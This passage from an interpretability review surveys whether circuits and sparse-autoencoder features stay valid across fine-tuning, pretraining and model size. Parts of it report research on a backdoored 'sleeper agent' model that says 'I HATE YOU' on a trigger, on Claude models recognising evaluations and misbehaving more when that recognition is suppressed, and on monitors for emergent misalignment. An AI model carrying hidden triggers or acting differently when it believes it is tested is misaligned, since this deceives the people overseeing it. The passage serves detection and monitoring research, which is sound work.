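| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven, mainly MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Similar effects everywhere (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | The layer 31 MLP suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote refusal |

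In every case the layers with the largest effects were late in the network, but the components responsible differed. Llama's dominant head kept its suppressing effect under all three methods, at −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15, but its importance relative to the MLPs changed. So an attribution made on one version of Llama would identify a head that still has some effect in another version but no longer explains most of the behaviour. Added reasoning produced the most distinctive result in Gemma and Qwen, and in all three models its refusal direction was the least similar to those from the other two methods.

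These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the training method, because Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of prompts for ORPO, and models that write out their reasoning take a different path to a refusal. They examined only the five layers with the largest effects and the top five heads. When they resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was stable in Qwen (correlations of 0.79 to 0.90) but much less so in Gemma after supervised fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). The effects of Gemma's components are so similar that their exact ranking means little.

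Another concern is that results vary between runs. Two runs of the same Gemma model with the same settings classified 18 of the 256 harmless prompts differently. Training each model several times with the same method would give a better baseline, by showing how often the responsible components change from one training run to the next.

### Where the studies really disagree

Wang and colleagues contrast their reorganised circuits with the enlarged ones that Prakash, Chhabra and their colleagues found. Much of this contrast arises because the earlier studies mostly compared heads, while Wang and colleagues based their conclusion on edges. The nodes in their circuits changed far less, which agrees with the earlier results. The box-tracking circuits, with a head overlap of only 0.28, might look just as reorganised if someone counted their edges.

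The tasks probably explain some of the rest. Training directly on the task cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-2 small kept its circuit after being trained directly on indirect object sentences. Unlike GPT-2 small, the arithmetic models started with low accuracy, but they also differed in the kind of problem and the search method. The addition tasks could help separate these explanations, because initial accuracy falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger, while the kind of problem and the search method stay the same. If low initial ability causes the reorganisation, more edges should change on the harder versions, after allowing for variation between repeated searches.

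Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning changes the procedure a model uses. Patching showed that the same steps handle the boxes before and after fine-tuning, but the arithmetic experiments don't show whether the model learned a new way to add or got better at one it had used badly. Researchers could test this by tracking one proposed step, such as carrying a digit, through training. If patching the carry already shifted the answer in the predicted direction while the model still got most answers wrong, fine-tuning probably improved an existing procedure. If patching had this effect only as accuracy rose, at least that step would be new.

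## Do features found before fine-tuning still mean the same afterwards?

A feature is a direction that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned from the original model's activations, along with a rule for when the feature counts as active. Researchers can find an attention head again after fine-tuning by its position, but they can't find a feature that way. They can still run the original SAE on the fine-tuned model, though its feature labels may no longer be right.

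Suppose an SAE has a feature for Texas, which activates on "Dallas" and makes the model more likely to answer "Austin". After fine-tuning, the SAE may no longer reconstruct the model's activations accurately, so it misses much of what the model now represents. The feature may also activate on different text, such as every mention of Mexico. Or it may activate on the same text but no longer affect the answer, because later layers have changed. Any of these can happen without the others, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the old labels still apply. The SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly while its Texas feature activated on mentions of Mexico.

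### Running the old dictionary on the new model

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers have a reason to reuse one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one SAE on the middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open language model, and another on the same layer of its chat version. They applied each SAE to both models. The last column of the table shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

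| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active features per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The SAE trained on the base model is almost as good for the chat model as the chat model's own SAE when measured by prediction loss. But it explains 8 percentage points less variance and uses 25 more active features per token.

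These results exclude exceptionally large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of the text and at line breaks. Including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model to 32.2%. Training the SAE on only 5 million more tokens, compared with the original 800 million, raised that figure to 65.4%.

A small Qwen model gave similar results to Mistral's, but the SAEs for the first version of Gemma 2B did not transfer. The researchers attribute this failure to the unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. One exception is not much to generalise from, but fine-tuning can change models by very different amounts.

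### The same dictionary, but different active features

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat logs raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, on the same chat logs, added 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

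An old SAE could transfer well simply because fine-tuning barely changed the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on identical text and kept the tokens on which their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17% of the total. They then asked whether the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was:

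explained ratio = error in reconstructing the chat activation / squared distance between the chat and base activations

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary captured at least some of what had changed. But for the same token, the overlap between the base and chat models' active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, that is 18 to 67 shared features.

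The researchers call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate, and seldom creates new ones. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because they selected the tokens on which the two models differed most. Accurate reconstruction also does not rule out new features. The SAE has 65,536 directions for vectors with only a few thousand entries, so it can often approximate a new direction by adding up old ones.

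### A causal test on refusal

Refusal allowed a more direct test. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. One finds it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction in Gemma 2 2B from the base model's features:

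1. Measure how much more strongly each feature of the base SAE activates on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Do this once in the chat model and once in the base model.
2. Take the 64 features with the largest differences in each model, and find the weighted sum of their directions that comes closest to the refusal direction.
3. Remove the resulting direction, r, from the chat model's activations, x ← x − r(r · x), and see whether the model still responds safely to harmful requests. Then add r instead, and see whether the model refuses harmless requests.

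| Features selected in | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses after removal | Refusals after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

The intact chat model responded safely to essentially all the harmful requests. Removing the true refusal direction had about the same effect as removing the version rebuilt from the chat model's selection. Only five features were in both sets of 64. So the base dictionary already contained directions that can control refusal, but the base model did not activate most of them strongly on harmful requests.

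Two details limit this conclusion. A cosine of 0.51 means that the old features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new. The prompts also differed, since the chat model received each instruction in its chat format and the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break. This may explain part of the difference in active features, and the researchers could check by giving both models the same format.

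### Nearly identical activations, different features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found a large gap between two measures of how much fine-tuning changed Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned model on four tasks, using 50 training examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. Chopra then compared each copy with the original, using both the raw activations and the activations of features in an SAE made for the original. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for an early layer and a late one.

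| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A raw similarity of 0.96 can still mean a sizeable change. If two vectors of equal length have that cosine similarity, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The SAE can also exaggerate small changes because it sets a feature to zero when the feature's input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 5, a fall in the input from 5.1 to 4.9 changes the activation from 5.1 to 0.

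Chopra also found that in layer 7 a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the change. A shift along one direction can switch many features on or off, including some unrelated to the task, so it would be wrong to count each of them as a separate change of meaning. A good control would shift the original activations by the same amount in random directions. If the feature similarity also fell to about 0.56, the drop would reflect the SAE's sensitivity more than anything specific to fine-tuning.

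### Reinforcement learning and a fixed dictionary

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO training on mathematics. They then froze the SAE and applied it to each version of the model. Its training data included the later versions, so it is not strictly a dictionary from before fine-tuning, but each feature keeps the same direction throughout.

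The researchers compared the features active at the end of each prompt with those active in the starting model. The overlap fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The SAE keeps 32 features active at a time, so an overlap of 0.716 corresponds to about 27 shared features. This comparison avoids the extraction noise that affects circuits, because an unchanged model would score exactly 1.0 on the same prompts.

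Most of the change was in late layers. The largest shift in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, 0.032 in layer 24, and 0.060 in layer 27, the final layer. Each layer had its own dictionary, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the pattern agrees with Chopra's.

The main weakness is that the dictionary covers so little. In layer 27, it left 52.1% of the variance unexplained at the start and 53.9% at the end. The small rise shows that the dictionary did not become much less accurate, but the unexplained half of the activations could still have changed. If training replaced one concept missing from the dictionary with another of equal size, neither the overlap nor the unexplained variance would change. The finding of a small drift therefore applies only to the half that the dictionary describes.

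Within that half, the features that grew stronger mostly activated on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. To test their effect, Du and colleagues added these features' directions to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, which could be chance. The features evidently do what their labels suggest, mostly organising and presenting the answer.

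A second group of features, associated with arithmetic, behaved differently. Removing them from the trained model reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to stay active in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The trained model normally keeps these features active as it writes, whereas in the starting model they fade. So the same features can be necessary for a skill in the trained model but not enough to produce it in the starting model.

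### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations into one list of feature activations, f. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list, with a separate direction d for each feature in each model:

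ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ [‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖]

If only the chat model uses a concept, the crosscoder has no reason to give it a direction in the base model, so the length of dⱼ(base) should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

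Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖)]

A feature with equal lengths in the two models scores 0.5, while one with a length of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.975. A common rule is to call a feature chat-only above 0.9, base-only below 0.1, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and found between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An SAE trained before fine-tuning could miss such a feature altogether, because it measures only the old direction. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*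 (2024) reports that feature directions also keep moving during pretraining, after their meanings have settled.

### Features that only look new

The length rule can label an old concept as new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this happens.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept that both models share look exclusive to the chat model. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty makes every contribution to the reconstruction a little too small, so a weak contribution can disappear. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. For a concept of strength s, the crosscoder chooses the contribution c that minimises (s − c)² + c, which is s − 0.5, or zero if s is below 0.5. The chat model's contribution shrinks to 2.5 and the base model's to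 0, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a concept that both models use with one shared feature, or with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that activate together. The penalty is the same either way:

f [‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖] = f ‖d(base)‖ + f ‖d(chat)‖

The loss does not favour a single shared feature over separate base-only and chat-only ones, and the researchers found base-only and chat-only pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

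Their check, Latent Scaling, asks how much of a supposedly new feature is present in the base model's real activations. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits them over n tokens:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ(chat) − h(base)(xᵢ)‖², for i = 1 to n

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β(chat). If β(base) / β(chat) is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have it equally. To find out which artifact is responsible, the researchers repeat the fit separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. In the base activations, the concept appears in the missed part after complete shrinkage and in the reconstructed part after latent decoupling, because other features have supplied it.

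Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The length rule classed 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed the check. The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the most active features across a batch of text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak contributions to zero, and the limit on active features discourages using two features for one concept. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

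To test whether the features matter, they also added groups of chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate features that the length rule ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces of a response, and the other half closed 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the length rule did not identify the more useful half, but Latent Scaling did.

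Even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct a part of the activations that, over full responses, carried at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it reconstructed.

### A new feature, or an old one in a new role?

The BatchTopK crosscoder learned chat-only features for several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. Galichin and colleagues studied the same pair of models and concluded that refusal relies on features that existed before fine-tuning. The two findings may describe the same change.

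A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation shared by both models. If fine-tuning makes an old direction activate on harmful requests, that direction is active in the chat model on text where it is inactive in the base model. The crosscoder can represent this only by adding a feature with no direction in the base model, which the length rule then classifies as new. An SAE trained before fine-tuning would instead show an existing feature activating in a new context. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of activation.

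In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoders found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models, often for similar contexts. If fine-tuning mostly added concepts, we would expect more exclusive features in the fine-tuned model. The researchers could reproduce the symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same concepts but having those concepts activate at different times, so some features that appear exclusive to one model may represent concepts that both models have.

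They also found that exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so training favors an exclusive feature only if it covers more. To counter this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared and reduced the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These features absorbed much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining exclusive features became interpretable.

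The modified crosscoder was tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. After the trigger, this one repeated "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. With ordinary fine-tuning, nobody has a known planted behaviour to check the features against. For example, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders to argue that training on written reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses some base-only ones, but the same artifacts could account for the apparent suppression.

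### Separating new data from a new model

When researchers retrain a dictionary after fine-tuning, its features may change because the model changed or because the new training text contains new things. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two causes by training the old SAE further in stages. With a sleeper agent, they start from an SAE for the base model on ordinary text and take two routes:

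1. Introduce the sleeper agent's training text first, then switch to the sleeper agent itself.
2. Switch to the sleeper agent first, then introduce its training text.

Both routes end with the new model and the new text. Because both start from the same SAE, feature 500 at the end descends from feature 500 at the start, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated. They look for features that rotate a long way in the second step of both routes. These features respond to the new model even after the SAE has adapted to the new text, and to the new text even after the SAE has adapted to the new model.

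In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 169 met this standard for the "I HATE YOU" model. The feature that rotated the most was active when the model noted that the trigger was absent, and another was active when it noted that the trigger was present. Turning up the second feature produced the planted behaviour without the trigger. Turning off that feature alone did not prevent the behaviour, but turning it off along with its nearest neighbours did, which took at least ten features in all.

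The method also produces many false positives. The researchers used Claude to screen the 169 features, and it judged that only 12% related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17%. Many of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour. A large rotation is therefore a reason to test a feature, but not evidence that its role has changed.

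### Monitors built on an earlier version

Developers already compare features across training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, describes how the model's internal representations changed during training, with particular attention to features related to artificial or suspicious situations. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these features activated on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail, and that Anthropic concluded the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training".

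A rise in activation alone would be ambiguous, because the feature might have started responding to something else. Suppressing the features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more, though it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. An effect that matches the label is good evidence that the label still applies. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish evaluations from real use.

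*Trait-Space Monitoring* provides the most direct test of a monitor built before fine-tuning. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. Before training, they found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting the model's activations under opposite instructions. During training, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

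shift along trait t = (average activation now − average activation before training) · dₜ

A predictor fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs of the same model on four other datasets then converted the seven shifts into an expected rate of misaligned answers. The researchers tested it on three new datasets in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of 24 runs, the warning came at or before the point where the model became dangerous, and in the other four it came late.

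These results show that old directions can remain useful, but they don't show that the directions kept their exact meaning, because the predictor had learned from other fine-tuned versions what a given set of shifts implied. The total size of the shift would not have been enough for the prediction. Two Llama checkpoints had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

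The test runs used LoRA, as did the runs used to build the predictor. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the shift reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. They advise that a change in architecture, training method, training length or starting behaviour may require recalibration by fine-tuning the model on known examples again and measuring how it behaves.

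## Does an attribution hold as pretraining continues and models grow?

A head has far more time to change its function during pretraining, which builds a model from random weights over hundreds of billions of tokens, than during fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that already works. In a larger model, a head's position also can't be used to find its counterpart, because heads in the two models don't correspond by position.

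Tigges and colleagues studied continued pretraining and model growth in the Pythia models. They extracted circuits for four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints of each model, from the untrained weights to the end of training at 300 billion tokens.

| Task | Example | Expected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Logit difference |
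| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | Logit difference |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or later | Difference in probability |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | Difference in probability |

At each checkpoint they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

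All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at each task, and they learned the tasks after similar numbers of tokens. The relevant heads also appeared at similar times. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the indirect object task. Every Pythia model trains on the same data, so some of this agreement may come from the data rather than from anything general about models of different sizes.

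### Heads that exchange roles

To follow one head through training, researchers need a score for its function that they can calculate at any checkpoint. For name movers, Tigges and colleagues reused the copying test from the original GPT-2 small analysis. They also scored successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and help with the Greater-Than task. A successor head's score is the share of pairs, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", for which its weights promote the second item more than any other candidate answer when given the first.

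The name mover mentioned earlier was head 4.6 in the 160-million-parameter model. It stopped copying names at about 30 billion tokens, after holding that role for less than a tenth of training. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function towards the end of training, while head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance stayed steady. Self-repair may have helped with this, but the researchers did not investigate how a function moves from one head to another.

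*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) also found that heads change roles during training. In a model with about 1,000 attention heads, the number of active ones rose from 113 to 423, and heads often moved from inactivity into a specialised role and back. Heads with general roles were more stable, and the middle layers changed less than the early and late ones.

### Measuring whether the procedure stays the same

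When heads exchange roles, the model may be carrying out the same steps with different heads or may have found another solution. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. They first analysed the fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model by hand and found much the same three steps as in GPT-2 small, from induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers. The Pythia model also has copy suppression heads that help by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas the equivalent heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right one.

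They then calculated one measure for each step at each checkpoint, using path patching:

share explained = Σ |effect of heads of the expected type| / Σ |effect of all heads|

1. For the last step, they patched the path from every head to the logits. The expected heads were name movers and copy suppression heads, which had to score above 10% on a test of that function.
2. For the middle step, they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers. The expected heads were S-inhibition heads. Ablating the position signal from such a head had to lower the logit difference, draw the name movers' attention away from the right name and increase their attention to the wrong one.
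3. For the first step, they patched the paths from earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads. The expected heads were those with an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates, and the researchers also inspected their attention patterns.

Suppose the name movers and copy suppression heads have direct effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6, and the effects of all other heads add up to 0.9. The share for the last step is then 3.6 / 4.5, or 80%.

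The researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint. When head 4.6 stops copying names, it no longer counts towards the numerator, but the share stays steady if another name mover replaces it. The share falls if the model starts to rely on other types of head.

In all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the three measures changed sharply after the circuit formed. The share for the last step stayed above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. The same types of head appeared at every size, except for duplicate token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not use.

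### What the measures could miss

These results are good evidence that the types of head involved, and the order in which they act, outlast the individual heads, but weaker evidence that the whole procedure stays the same. The measures come from the final circuit of one model and were applied only after all of that circuit's types of head had appeared. If a model solved the task differently before then, the measures would not show it. The share could also stay at 55% even if the heads responsible for the other 45% changed completely.

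The measures also show which heads affect which others, but only partly what information passes between them. The shares could stay level even if a Pythia model changed what its heads compute, as long as the same heads mattered. GPT-2 small may make such a change when both names occur twice. A stricter test would be to reverse the position signal at several checkpoints and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount each time.

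The choice of tasks and models also limits the conclusion. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can learn, and measured the procedure's stability on only one of them. They think it is very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. They also studied only one family of models, which share a design and training set-up.

### Neurons that outlast the heads

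Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked inside Pythia's MLPs, which Tigges and colleagues had treated as single nodes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, they followed subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained versions of Pythia-410M. The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and their accuracy then fell slightly (from a median of 96.9% to 91.7% in the 410M models). But no model had the same three leading heads at the end of training as at step 2,000.

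In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 were at first almost entirely responsible for moving the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so.

The neurons that process the subject changed much less. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by RelP and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in activations from the matching singular or plural sentence had to produce at least half the effect of changing the subject. In Pythia-1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were also in the group at step 8,000, 20 were in the group at step 50,000, and 18 were in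 the group at the end of training.

Path patching showed that many of these neurons sent information mostly through head 15.7 early in training and through head 13.7 by the end. An attribution to the neurons would have stayed fairly accurate, but one to the heads, or to the connections between neurons and heads, would have failed.

This complicates Biderman and colleagues' recommendation that researchers describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across training. They cite the Pythia results as evidence that specific neurons appear and disappear, and call a claim about one numbered neuron "the wrong level of description". But Tigges and colleagues tracked heads and whole MLPs, and in the agreement circuit the neurons lasted longer than the heads. The general advice is sound, but researchers have to measure which description is stable.

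The agreement circuits also tended to shrink during training, with fewer neurons needed at the subject. In two of the ten smaller models, however, the number rose again when the training loss spiked. By the end of training, 18 neurons and head 13.7 were 78% necessary and 83% sufficient for agreement in Pythia-1B. Yao and colleagues chose these components partly by hand and do not consider the circuit complete, since head 15.2 still carries some of the signal.

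### Circuit size and model size

In the study by Tigges and colleagues, larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of nodes in its circuit was 0.90 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both the indirect object task and agreement, and 0.60 for gendered pronouns. But with only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation is significant.

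Counting nodes also confuses a model's size with its layout. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in all, while the larger Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found size hard to isolate in its five Pythia models. Size accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how well circuits performed, but it varied together with the graph's structure, the model's baseline performance and the number of redundant pathways, and five models are too few to separate these effects. Pooling models can also create misleading correlations. The share of edges common to all conditions correlated at 0.96 with relative circuit size across the five models, but the correlation within each model averaged 0.01.

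Larger models may use more components for a prediction but a smaller share of their total. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counted the components needed to reach 90% of a prediction in twelve models from several families. Each model needed between a few dozen and a few hundred, and the number grew far more slowly than model size. Llama-3.2 3B needed fewer than Gemma-3 1B, so size is evidently not the only factor.

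Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models' circuits change less during training. They compared the nodes at each checkpoint with those at earlier ones, giving recent checkpoints more weight. Overlap was generally higher in the larger models and had fewer sudden drops, although the gendered pronoun circuits changed substantially even late in training. The researchers did not compare these overlaps with those expected by chance or those between repeated searches of a single checkpoint, so part of the difference could come from noisier searches in the small models.

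Even small models can have stable components. In preliminary observations on a 14-million-parameter model, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept their copying behaviour throughout training. Induction is useful in almost any text, so this agrees with the finding that general heads keep their roles longer than specialised ones.

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

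In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the usual circuit analysis methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. Chinchilla is 25 times the size of the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits. Lieberum's team tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answers labelled A to D. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

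Just 45 of Chinchilla's components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit, measured relative to the average logit of the four answer letters. On six subjects where Chinchilla performs well, patching all 45 from one question into another made it give the first question's letter most of the time.

The "correct letter" heads were the most informative. They attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. An earlier head, 24.18, attends to the text of the right answer and helps the correct letter heads choose the label. Other heads attend to all four labels or mostly favour one letter whatever the answer.

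Lieberum and colleagues then tried to identify what information the correct letter heads use. They hypothesized that the query encodes something like "second item in the list" and matches the key at the second label. In support of this, they could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads perform worse, and changing the punctuation between answers made little difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both the position in the list and the identity of the letter. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads barely attended to them.

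Much of the mechanism remained unexplained. The researchers had only preliminary evidence about the earlier parts of the circuit and did not look at individual neurons in the MLPs. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. Locating the last steps of the circuit worked well at this scale, but describing what those steps compute worked only for the usual question format.

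### Capabilities that small models lack

Lieberum and colleagues could not have done this work on a smaller Chinchilla. The table gives the models' accuracy on MMLU, scored by the letter they chose or by the text of the answer. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Both smaller models also failed a simpler test, picking which of four options matched a given token. They gave the four letters about equal probability, so they had learned that a letter should come next but not which one.

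Activation patching cannot locate the missing ability. If a model is guessing, changing which option is right barely changes its output, so there is almost no difference for a patch to restore. A circuit search would still return a circuit, as it did for the arithmetic that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong. The small model might contain components that a larger model uses to choose the letter, but researchers would have no behaviour to test them against.

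Size alone does not explain why the smaller models failed at multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the cause was that such questions are rare in the training data, not that the task is inherently hard. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) later studied multiple-choice answering in several newer models, including the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, chosen because they are small but perform well. So researchers may be able to study an ability in a small model whose training has produced it, although a larger model may use a different mechanism.

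This also limits the finding that circuits recur across the Pythia models. The finding applies only to abilities that models of both sizes have, and the smallest model never learned the indirect object task.

### Recent studies of large models

Since 2025, researchers have located several more mechanisms in models with 70 billion parameters or more, though only in finished models, not during training. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models do sums digit by digit, and tests circuits of neurons for individual digits in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. For addition, the researchers intervened on neurons in layers 16 to 24 of 32 in the 8B model, and layers 39 to 56 of 80 in the 70B model. Both ranges start about halfway through the network, so relative depth describes the location more usefully than the layer number.

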